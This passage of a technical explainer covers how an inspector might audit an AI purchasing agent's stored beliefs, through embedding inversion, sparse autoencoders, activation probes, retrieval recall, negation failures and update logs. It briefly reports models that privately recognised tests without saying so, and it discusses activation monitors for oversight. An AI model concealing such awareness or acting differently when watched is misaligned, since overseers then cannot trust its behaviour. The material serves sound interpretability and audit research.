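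This works only if the firm stores its vectors at full precision. Many firms round them to save space, and Seputis and Langerak recommend rounding to eight bits per number to protect against inversion. On one collection, rounding reduced the overlap between vec2text's reconstructions and the originals from 59 to 19 without changing search quality, as measured by BLEU, which scores shared runs of words from 0 to 100. On short questions from Quora, the score fell only from 36 to 27. Adding random noise to the vectors has a similar effect on vec2text, though Zhang and colleagues report that ZSinvert still works at a noise level of 0.01, which Seputis and Langerak found to be the best setting for defence. These protections against theft also make the vectors less useful to the firm's own inspector if the original text is lost.

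### Splitting an embedding into named concepts

Inversion tries to recover the sentence. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the vector down into a short list of concepts, each with a strength. It is a small network with two halves:

z = TopK(W x + b)

x̂ = V z + c

Here x is the embedding, and W, V, b and c are numbers that the network learns. The first half turns the embedding into a much longer list z and sets all but the largest k entries to zero. The second half uses the remaining entries to compute x̂, an approximation of the embedding. Training minimises the error |x − x̂|². Because the network rebuilds every embedding from only a few entries, each entry tends to specialise in one recurring theme. Researchers then show a language model the texts that activate an entry most strongly and prompt it to name what those texts have in common.

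*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) did this for SimLM, an encoder used in search. One example is a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s. By far the strongest concept in its embedding was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", and the next four concerned income, culture and fashion, inflation, and salary trends. A reader could tell from this list what the passage was about, but not that it gives the average income in 1960 as 5,315 dollars.

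To test the names, Park and colleagues showed annotators the concepts from one passage, along with that passage and nine others, and asked which passage the concepts came from. The annotators were right for 94.3% of 600 passages. In a second test, the annotators saw the concepts for a query and two passages and had to predict which passage the encoder would rank higher. They were right 90 to 94% of the time. The second result is useful to an inspector who wants to know why a search did or didn't return the Norden record.

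The first test was easier than an inspector's task. The nine other passages were a random sample from a large web collection, so most must have covered quite different subjects. An inspector needs to distinguish "hold Norden orders until the certificate is renewed" from "Norden has renewed its certificate, so orders can go ahead", which probably share most of their concepts. Embeddings also represent negation poorly, so even a ban and a permission may have nearly the same vector.

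The concepts also leave out some of the vector. With 32 concepts per text, the rebuilt embeddings missed about 19% of the variation in the originals, and a standard measure of search quality fell by a fifth. With 128 concepts, the loss was about 11%, but the concepts were less clear. When Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that activated a concept and one that didn't, it picked out the odd one 86% of the time with 32 concepts per text and 76% with 128. The inspector can't tell whether the decisive word of a commitment is in the part the concepts leave out.

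A precise concept may still be ambiguous. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, split the embeddings of another encoder, E5, into 12,288 concepts. One of them responds to the number 21, and the sentences that activate it include one about a player's shirt number and one about 21 deaths. If a record about Norden activated this concept, an inspector would learn that the record contains the number 21 but not whether it refers to days, valves or a date in May. Another concept, "Ajax", covers a football club, a warship and a Greek hero.

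Shin and Kim also tested how changing concepts affects a search. For a query about safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, they set the concept "Industrial Safety" to zero and searched again with the rebuilt vector. The former top result dropped to ninth place, and sentences about regulations moved up. This is better evidence than a plausible name for the concept, because it shows that the concept affects which records the system finds. It doesn't show what those records commit anyone to.

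### Latent memory and the missing original

The inspector has less to work with if the agent keeps the ban as latent memory, which may never have existed as text.

Builders use latent memory to save space in the prompt, since a written memory takes up space in proportion to its length, whether or not it helps with the task. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) runs every memory through a language model once and saves some of the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes as it processes the text. When the agent needs a memory, the software inserts a variable number of these vectors into the prompt in place of the words. A small network, trained on success at the task, sets the number for each memory. On questions about long conversations, accuracy was about 25% higher in relative terms than with the strongest competing method.

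Hu and colleagues sort latent memories by origin:

- Reuse: the system saves vectors that the model computed while reading and loads them again later.
- Transform: the system prunes, merges or compresses such vectors.
- Generate: a trained module produces new vectors that summarise a long text or a whole series of actions.

A reused memory comes from a particular text, so an inspector could try to identify that text. A generated memory might condense 50 emails, a price list and the outcomes of three orders into a handful of vectors. No single sentence corresponds to it, and two people could summarise it differently and both be right. vec2text would have no original text to recover, and an inspector would have none to re-embed. Hu and colleagues also warn that generated memories can drift or accumulate errors as the system repeatedly reads and rewrites them. Even if a log shows that a latent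 entry began with the email of 3 March, that email may reveal little about what the entry holds in June.

Some designs, such as ElasticMem, store the source text of each memory next to its vectors, so an inspector can read what was stored. But a retrieved memory may not reach the model, because the network that allots space can give it no vectors. The ban would then appear in the list of retrieved records without influencing the order. To detect this, the inspector would need a log of the allotments as well as the retrievals.

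*Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* describes a system better suited to audits. It extracts short three-part facts, such as (Norden, order status, on hold), and searches them by vector. It then passes the selected facts to the answering model as text, so an inspector can read exactly what that model received. With the largest model tested, the system was also more accurate than a purely latent memory, answering 63% of questions correctly compared with 55%. However, three short fields leave little room for the condition that ends a ban.

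Hu and colleagues recommend text memory for legal and compliance work, where someone may have to prove where information came from. They consider latent memory better for privacy because it is hard to read. Many people thought the same of embeddings before vec2text recovered text from them, so this advantage may last only until someone finds a better way to decode latent memory.

### Probes and translations of activations

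Tools for reading latent memory come from research on activations, the values inside a network while it runs. The simplest tool is a linear probe. For a vector h it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function and p is the estimated probability that some statement about h is true. The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples with known answers. To learn how the latent ban on Norden ends, the inspector could have the same system store several hundred made-up bans, half of them ending on a fixed date and half on the renewal of a certificate. They would train a probe to tell the two apart, test it on bans it had not seen, and then apply it to the real entry.

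If the probe were right on 95% of the unseen bans, its answer would be some evidence of what the vector contains. But if the real ban ends when the manager gives permission, the probe will still output a date or a certificate. A high score also shows only that the vector contains the information, not that the model uses it.

Other methods don't need a question in advance. Anthropic's Jacobian lens produces words for the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It uses the effect of small changes in the activations on later computation, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version, which they present as preliminary work, groups similar activations, gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings and filters out spurious words. It revealed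 the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But even a clean reading is a set of words, and "Norden", "order" and "certificate" could refer to a ban or to its withdrawal.

Natural language autoencoders go further and produce whole descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In principle, the texts would give people the readable account of the model's state at a given moment that thought logging calls for.

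These texts may report the model's state or only the verbalizer's guess about it. Training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even understandable. A description earns a high reward if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The two copies could therefore come to use a phrase in a sense that readers would not recognize, or the verbalizer could surround one accurate detail with others that merely sound likely. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it could infer from an activation that a text concerns valves and a certificate, then invent a sensible ban without finding one in the activation.

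The evidence for the descriptions' broad findings is encouraging so far. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. They revealed facts about a user that the context implied, such as gender or occupation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also indicated cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases by other means, including changing the prompt. In another test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

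These successes show that the descriptions contain real information about the model, but not that any particular detail is right. Facts that the context implies are the hardest to judge, because a guess from the general subject would often produce them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then confirmed their findings independently, which suggests that an inspector should treat a translation as a lead to follow up.

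Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team recently moved away from trying to fully explain how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to the inspector's question about the order of 28 April. Lindsey argues that as less of the reasoning appears in writing, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

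A translation needs to be more accurate for an audit than for monitoring. A monitor that reads thousands of activations can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as people investigate its alarms. The inspector has only one entry about Norden, and one wrong word in its translation could reverse the conclusion of their report.

### Tests that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether inversion can recover an embedding's lost text by using pairs of commitments that differ in one decisive detail, such as "until 1 June" and "until 1 July", "renewed" and "reviewed", or "Norden" and "Nordan". They would embed one member of each of 200 pairs, run the inversion, and count how often the result contained the right detail. They would repeat the test with vectors from unrelated texts to find out how often the software produces the right detail by chance. Guessing between the two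 members would be right about 100 times out of 200. A method that was right 120 times would almost certainly be reading something from the vector, since guessing would get that many right only about three times in a thousand. But it would still be wrong 40% of the time, which would make it nearly useless for a single record.

Concept names need a harder version of the test that Park and colleagues gave their annotators, in which all ten passages concern the same supplier and differ only in what the agent has committed to do. If people could still pick the right passage, the concepts would carry some information about commitments. If their success rate fell towards 10%, the rate expected from guessing, the concepts would be useful only for sorting records by subject.

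For a latent memory built from a known text, researchers could store notes that the translator has never seen, translate the resulting memories and compare the translations with the notes. They should also swap the memories of two notes. A translation based on the memory will change with the swap, while a guess from the surrounding context will stay the same. As a further check, they could store the translation as a new note with the same system and see whether the resulting memory resembles the original. This is the counterpart of re-embedding, but it is stricter than the reconstructor's test because the system that made the memory was not trained together with the translator and shares none of its private phrases.

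None of this works for a memory that a module has distilled from months of activity, because there is no original note to compare with the translation. An inspector could come to trust the translation only by testing its predictions against the agent's behaviour. If, according to the translation, the ban on Norden ends with a new certificate, the firm can show one copy of the agent a valid certificate and another copy a calendar set to July, and see whether each one orders.

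## Can an inspector find every stored belief that matters?

Suppose the purchasing agent has 10,000 plain-text records. The inspector can read any record but doesn't have time to read them all, and wants to test the claim "nothing in this store permits an order from Norden". The record "Supplier 4471: urgent orders under 500 euros may go ahead" is enough by itself to refute the claim, because supplier 4471 is Norden.

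The obvious tool is the agent's own similarity search. Builders design it to give the agent a few useful records at a time, whereas an inspector needs all the records that bear on the question. Two standard measures capture the difference:

precision = relevant records returned / all records returned

recall = relevant records returned / all relevant records

If 12 records concern Norden and the search returns five of them and nothing else, precision is 1 and recall is 5/12, or about 0.42. Those five may be enough for the agent, but the inspector has missed seven records, any of which could be the permission. The inspector can't tell this from the output, because the search returns five records whether the store holds 12 relevant ones or none.

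### Limits of ranking by similarity

Asking for 100 results instead of five may still not be enough for the inspector, even with very simple questions. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) wrote 50,000 short texts about invented people and the things each one likes, then asked 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with exactly two correct texts. The best encoders struggled to get 20% of the correct texts into their top 100.

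Part of the reason is geometric. If a store has n records, C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k records that someone might want. For every such set to be retrievable by some query,

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where d is the number of entries in each vector and 2γ is the gap in similarity between the wanted records and the rest. Each set needs its own query vector, these query vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in d dimensions. With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 records, an encoder needs at least 233 dimensions to make every set of 100 retrievable, and 1,354 for every set of 1,000.

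A vector of 1,536 numbers exceeds both minimums, so the formula alone doesn't rule out similarity search for the purchasing agent's store. But real encoders do much worse than the formula allows. Weller and colleagues also made a version with only 46 texts, for which 12 dimensions are enough in principle. Encoders with up to 4,096 dimensions could not find every correct text, even when they returned 20 results per question.

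Keyword search was nearly perfect on the same questions, but when the researchers replaced the words in the texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by more than 89%. The score of one of the better encoders fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 texts.

### Sentences and their opposites

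An inspector also needs to tell a ban from a permission, and cosine similarity is poor at this. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations, embedded with the SONAR encoder. The original sentence says that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may not be available", which reverses the meaning, gave a similarity of 0.98 to the original, higher than the 0.96 for "may very well be available", which agrees with it.

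In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared nine encoders on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The table shows the sentence's similarity to a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and to its own negation. People had rated the paraphrase's similarity to the sentence at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Negation | Paraphrase | Difference |
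|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Eight of the nine encoders put the negation closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. This example is less favourable to the encoders than most. Across many pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders put the paraphrase closer about 77% of the time and the negation closer in the rest.

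These comparisons partly measure how many words changed. People usually negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) attributes the poor scores mainly to this difference. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in 79 to 90% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The test sets are small, with ten pairs of each kind, but they suggest that some encoders do register negation and that a large change in wording can outweigh it. The problem remains for an inspector, because stored records do differ in this way. A ban and its withdrawal often share every word but one, while two notes of the same ban may share only the supplier's name.

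### "May order" and "may not order"

Because opposites lie close together, a query about the ban should also bring up a permission, which helps an inspector who wants everything about Norden. The danger comes from software that treats high similarity as agreement.

An agent's store might receive "The agent may not order from Norden" in March and, after an email from the salesman, "The agent may order from Norden" in May. Their similarity might be 0.97. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, includes a filter that removes a text as redundant if its similarity to another is above 0.95. Depending on which record the filter keeps, the store would contain either the ban, with no sign that anyone tried to lift it, or the permission, with no sign that there was ever a ban. Reading all the remaining records would not reveal the conflict, so the inspector would need the message log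 or a log of deletions. On Frias's test texts, this filter dropped the conflicting text between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on the encoder.

The Belief Engine merges duplicates more safely because it compares only claims it has marked as taking the same side. In Mem0's original design, a language model decides what to do with similar memories. There, the similarity between opposite claims even helps, because Mem0 retrieves the ban for the model when the permission arrives.

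An inspector can make the same mistake as the filter if they check the store against the message log automatically, by embedding each record and its source message and flagging pairs with low similarity. Frias tested a working system of this type, which was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing, and did so when similarity fell below 0.60. He gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them, because even the least similar scored 0.83. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and scored 0.96.

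A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the system did little better than chance even with the threshold tuned on the test data. Changes of "must" to "should" were among the hardest to detect, and in one of the two test sets every such change scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Changes to quantities were nearly as hard to detect. A check like this could therefore miss a record that changed the manager's limit from 500 euros to 5,000, or a firm ban to a recommendation.

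### How far retraining helps

There are two ways to make vectors more sensitive to negation. Cao's method leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each of the vector's entries counts. Using examples that consist of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, it calculates how much entry k contributes on average to rating the paraphrase above the negation. If that contribution, scaled so that the largest is 1, is v_k, the entry's new weight is

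w_k = exp(a v_k) / Σ exp(a v_i)

where the sum runs over all entries and a larger a favours the useful entries more strongly. An inspector could apply these weights to vectors already in a store.

The improvement is moderate. When eight encoders had to choose between a paraphrase and a simple negation, their average accuracy rose from 77% to 82%. A harder test offered three sentences that combined negations with antonyms, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On that test, the weights, learned from 1,000 examples of the same kind, raised the average from 59% to 75%. Cao also tested three larger encoders built on language models. The accuracy of the best, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, rose from 82% to 87%.

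The other way is to retrain the encoder. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four negations and two hedged versions ("reportedly", "it is not entirely clear") of each of 31,000 sentences. They then trained the encoder MPNet to move the hedged versions closer to the original and the negations further away. Before training, the similarity scores for "Global warming is real" were 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, they were 0.39 and 0.85.

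Search improved much less than that example suggests. Each item in the NevIR benchmark has two documents and two queries that differ in a negation, and the encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing gets 25% of items right. MPNet got 8% right before retraining and 41% afterwards, but its average score on ordinary search tasks dropped from 43 to 36. A firm that retrained its encoder to separate bans from permissions might therefore find fewer records overall. It would also have to embed the whole store again, which requires the original texts.

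### Keywords and fields

Tenure instead searches by name and filters by fields such as project, status and date. Its creator (Flynt, 2026, *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*) also built PrecisionMemBench, the benchmark on which Tenure does best.

Each belief in Tenure has a main name and a list of aliases, so a belief about the software Kubernetes also lists "k8s". For each query, Tenure first excludes beliefs that belong to another user or project or that a later belief has replaced. It ranks the rest with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives rare words more weight, and counts matches with names and aliases most heavily. If the Norden records listed "Supplier 4471" as an alias, a search for "Norden" would find the exception for urgent orders.

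PrecisionMemBench loads 35 beliefs into a memory system and runs 89 cases, 77 of them single queries and 12 of them turns in longer sessions. Each case specifies which beliefs the search has to return and which it must not return. The benchmark checks the search results directly, before any model uses them to write an answer, because a capable model can answer well even if its search has returned the whole store. An earlier version of the paper, *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval*, gave a mean precision of 0.05 to 0.08 for the competing memory systems. The current version has 12 comparison configurations with a wider range, from 0.05 to 0.47. Some of its results are:

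| System | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain vector search | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Mem0 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Cognee | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Open Knowledge Format | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Supermemory | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Flynt ran the plain vector search with three encoders whose vectors had 768, 1,024 and 4,096 entries. All three had a precision of 0.09 and perfect recall. The identical scores suggest that the number of results mattered more than the encoder, since a search that always returns 11 beliefs when only one is right cannot have a precision above about 0.09.

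Tenure's perfect score does not prove that keyword search is better than vector search. Flynt wrote both the system and the test, and one category of cases is named after a Tenure component that summarizes the user's lasting preferences. He did invite the other developers to check their results, and reran the benchmark after one of them fixed faults in its system. An outside project, ctrl-memory, passed nine cases with keyword search alone and 42 after switching to hybrid search. Adding tolerance for misspellings and filters for project and outdated beliefs raised the total to 54. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the fields and filters.

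Precision also matters less to an inspector than to an agent. A search with perfect recall and a precision of 0.09 makes the inspector read about 11 records to find each relevant one, which is tedious but safe. Missing a record is worse, and a search with low precision can also miss records. In one case, two beliefs were relevant to a query about what an authentication service depended on. One recorded the service's link to a database called Redis, and the other described Redis itself. Mem0 had stored both, but it returned the first along with 17 irrelevant beliefs and missed the second.

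Flynt, Tenure's designer, prefers a search that returns nothing for a new word to one that returns doubtful matches, and expects the system to learn the word as an alias for next time. An inspector would choose the opposite, because the first miss may be the one that matters to an audit. Tenure's ordinary search also leaves out replaced beliefs, so an inspector who wanted to know about a ban that ended in May would have to look in the history.

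### Reading the whole store

The surest way to avoid missing a record is to export the entire store and read it. Ma and colleagues measured how well this works when a language model does the reading, in an experiment where simulated users revealed hidden traits while getting help with ordinary tasks.

The tasks gave users chances to reveal a trait without naming it. For example, one user asking whether to pay off a loan early said they would not "burn liquidity for crumbs", which shows caution about money. After the last conversation, a model read the store and filled in each trait, and another model scored each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. The scores below are averages over five categories of traits.

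| What the system stores | Records per user | Whole store | Top five results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn of the conversation | 155 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 109 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 204 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Entries chosen by a trained model (Mem-T) | 471 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

For the first three systems, restricting the model to search results lowered the score by between 0.07 and 0.14. The store of complete conversations had the highest score when the model read everything, but A-Mem's notes were easier to search. A full export can fail if it is too long for the model's context. Mem-T's records averaged about 1,000 characters, so 471 of them didn't fit together, and the score fell sharply. An inspector could avoid this by splitting the export into batches.

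Even a complete export that fits does not guarantee a complete audit. The first system kept every word, so nothing was lost in storage. Yet the reader failed to reconstruct 481 of its 1,550 traits although, according to a judging model, the user had revealed enough. Some of these cases may be errors in the model's judgments, since human reviewers checked 30 such cases from across the experiment and confirmed the evidence in 22. The reader could have worked out the remaining traits from the text but did not.

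One-off events were much harder to recover than preferences. With the whole store available, these three systems scored about 0.77 for how users liked to be helped and 0.42 to 0.45 for past events that had shaped them. With five search results, their event scores fell to 0.24 to 0.35. Users state preferences often and directly, whereas an event may come up only once, and its meaning depends on what it led to. An exception a manager granted once, for one reason, is more like an event than a preference, so a summary of the agent's "purchasing rules" could easily leave it out.

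### Random samples

If the store is too large to read, the inspector can read a random sample. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 records are wrong and the inspector reads 150. The chance that all 150 are correct is

9,980/10,000 × 9,979/9,999 × … × 9,831/9,851 ≈ 0.74

because each correct record that the inspector draws leaves one fewer to draw. The chance of finding at least one wrong record is therefore about 26%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to read about 1,390 records. If only one record mattered, such as the exception for supplier 4471, a sample of 150 would contain it 1.5% of the time.

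A clean sample can also leave many errors undetected. If the inspector reads 150 records and finds no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 200 of the 10,000 are wrong. That may be enough to support a general claim about the store, such as "at least 95% of these records match their sources", but it is far too little to establish that "no record permits an order from Norden".

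Sampling works much better if the inspector knows where errors are likely. If all 20 wrong records are among the 1,000 oldest, a random sample of 150 from those 1,000 will include at least one wrong record about 96% of the time. But the inspector learns nothing from this sample about the other 9,000 records.

### An audit of the Norden claim

The methods fail in different places, so it makes sense to combine them:

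| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Names, supplier numbers and exact phrases | Misses records in other words |
| Structured fields | All records with a given supplier, type or status | Depends on correct and complete fields |
| Similarity search | Leads in unexpected wording | Gives no sign of what it has missed |
| Full export | Claims that no record of some kind exists | Takes long to read, and a reader can overlook things |
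| Random sample | Estimates of how many records are wrong | Rarely contains a single decisive record |

To check the claim about Norden, the inspector should first export every record directly from the database, including archived and replaced ones, and confirm that the number of records matches the database's own count. Next, they should look up every name and number the firm uses for Norden and pull all records that contain any of these or have Norden in the supplier field. This search already finds the exception for supplier 4471, which a search for the name alone missed.

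That leaves records such as "Valve suppliers on the old list keep their standing orders", which permits orders from Norden but contains no name or number. A language model can read the whole export to look for them. Mem0 records averaged 205 characters in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. At that length, 10,000 records come to about two million characters, or 25 batches of 400 records. Each batch should include the firm's list of names and supplier groups, because a record in one batch may make sense only with information from another.

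Before relying on the result, the inspector can measure the recall of the whole procedure on a copy of the store. A colleague adds 20 invented permissions for Norden in varied wording, some identifying it only by a supplier number or a group, and the inspector counts how many the procedure finds. If it finds 12, it probably misses real permissions too, and the inspector can't safely report that "no record permits an order". If it finds all 20, the true recall for records of that kind is very likely above 85%. The real records could still be harder to find than the invented ones, especially if the colleague didn't anticipate how the agent words its notes.

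## Is a stored belief supported by evidence, and can its changes be traced?

Suppose the inspector's search returns the record "Norden's valves leak because its safety certificate lapsed". The message log contains the manager's email about the certificate and a later message from a technician who found a leak in an old Norden valve. Nobody wrote that the lapse caused the leak. The agent added the "because" when it compressed the two messages into one sentence. The record is readable and easy to find, and both halves of it are true, but the firm has no evidence for the causal link.

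To catch a stored belief that evidence doesn't support, an inspector has to compare the record with what the agent had seen when it wrote the record. If the record has changed since then, the inspector also needs to know when it changed, which message changed it, and whether anyone could have altered the history of changes afterwards.

### Comparing a record with its sources

In many memory systems, records cite the passages that the model used to write them. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested how reliable these citations are. Their method, DerivAudit, judges every record twice, first using only the cited passages, then adding up to 12 passages that a keyword search finds in the earlier conversation, with a limit of 16 in total. The second judgement excludes everything that came after the record. Other stored memories don't count as independent evidence either, since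 a memory could otherwise support a copy of itself.

DerivAudit splits each record into the claims that must all be true for it to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved, that the job was real and that the job was the reason. The record counts as supported only if the passages support every claim. Two instances of a language model labelled each claim independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

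Liu and Zhao applied the method to 400 memories, half of them from the LoCoMo conversations and half from a similar collection called HaluMem:

| Evidence available to the judge | LoCoMo records supported | HaluMem records supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages only | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Cited passages and earlier history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

An inspector who relied only on the citations would have rejected about half of the records. In about 60% of the cases where the citations were insufficient, the earlier history contained the missing support, so the memories were sound and only their citations were incomplete. For example, the ban on Norden might cite the email of 3 March but not the price list that identifies Norden as supplier 4471. In such a case, the inspector should ask for a better citation and leave the belief unchanged.

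When checked against the wider history, 78 of the 400 records were still unsupported or contradicted. Contradictions were rare, so most of these records went beyond the evidence. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her friends as supportive. The stored memory says she is building the academy with their support. This kind of error is serious for an agent's commitments because it could record a commitment where none exists, for example by storing a ban under consideration as one already imposed.

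Failing to find support for a record is weaker evidence against it than finding a contradiction, so Liu and Zhao classed records as unresolved when the keyword search had reached its limit.

In principle, software could make this comparison before it saves a record, as the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System checks evidence before it accepts a change. Liu and Zhao tested three open models as checkers, and each accepted at least 59% of the unsupported records, whether it saw the citations or the wider history. True fragments seem to mislead the checkers. In a controlled test, Qwen accepted 88% of invalid records when the history contained plausible pieces of them, but only 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those pieces.

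Asking a checker for more detail can also make it reject valid records. When Gemma had to verify four extra facts, all known to be true, its acceptance of valid records fell from 93% to 3%. Qwen's fell only from 99% to 98%. The three checkers are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to a firm that uses a stronger one.

### Records that a model keeps rewriting

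Many agents regularly merge and reword their notes, which can make an accurate record inaccurate. Liu and Zhao followed memories through four rounds of this rewriting. With Gemma, the share of memories in which the time of an event had changed rose from 8% to 70%, and the share in which an event's status (planned, uncertain or done) had changed rose from 16% to 78%. Other conditions also varied between the rounds, so rewriting may not account for all of the increase.

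Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated the effect of rewriting stored lessons. They took 19 puzzles from a set based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions to the same puzzles and had it write general lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons in one pass, it still solved all 19. When it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to 53% by the tenth round. Since every solution was correct, the errors must have come from the rewriting.

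To find out which part of the process did the damage, they restricted what the model could do at each update:

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

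Editing entries in place was the most harmful single step, partly because lessons tend to lose the conditions under which they apply. If the same happened to the ban on Norden, "Do not order from Norden until its safety certificate is renewed" would shrink to "Avoid Norden", and the inspector would report a permanent ban. This example is an extrapolation, since the experiment measured success at puzzles, not the accuracy of commitments. Performance also fell with stronger models. An agent built on GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. When it managed its own memory, its score peaked at 80% and was 68% after 400 steps.

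Merging can also make a source look more authoritative than it was. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call this authority collapse in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The merged record keeps a claim but drops the limits on how anyone may use it, so a technician's "I'd avoid Norden for now" could become a company rule. They cite tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

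The safest remedy is to keep the original messages and treat every summary as derived from them and replaceable. Zhang and Lin's team recommend this to improve the agent's performance, and an inspector also needs the originals to make the comparison in DerivAudit.

### A log of each update

The originals show whether a belief has support, but not which message changed it or by how much. Pranav Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory system called Nous that stores this information. For each attribute of a person or thing, Nous keeps a probability distribution over the possible values. Each time it updates a distribution, it adds an entry, called a delta, to a log. The delta contains the distribution before and after, the time, the text of the evidence and the surprise, measured in bits:

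S = −log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the system assigned to the reported value x before the report. A value with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits.

The new distribution comes from Bayes' rule:

p_after(v) = L(v) p_before(v) / Σ L(w) p_before(w)

The likelihood L(v) is 1 − ε if v is the reported value and ε/(n − 1) for each of the other values, where n is the number of values and ε is 0.01. Suppose that in early May Nous gives "lapsed" a probability of 0.87, "valid" 0.08 and "unknown" 0.05, and a message arrives that Norden has renewed its certificate. The three products are

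- valid: 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0792
- lapsed: 0.005 × 0.87 = 0.00435
- unknown: 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025

They add up to 0.0838, and dividing each by this sum gives the new distribution. The log then contains this delta:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Belief | Norden, status of safety certificate |
| Before | lapsed 0.87, valid 0.08, unknown 0.05 |
| After | lapsed 0.052, valid 0.945, unknown 0.003 |
| Surprise | 3.64 bits |
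| Time | 6 May, 10:14 |
| Evidence | "Norden has renewed its certificate" |

An inspector can redo the calculation and also work backwards to find how much weight the software gave the message. The odds of "valid" against "lapsed" were 0.08/0.87, or about 0.092, before the update and about 18.2 after it. That is an increase by a factor of 198, which equals 0.99/0.005, so Nous treated the message as almost certainly correct. The delta has no sender field, so the inspector has to check the message log to see whether the message came from the certificate registry or from Norden's salesman.

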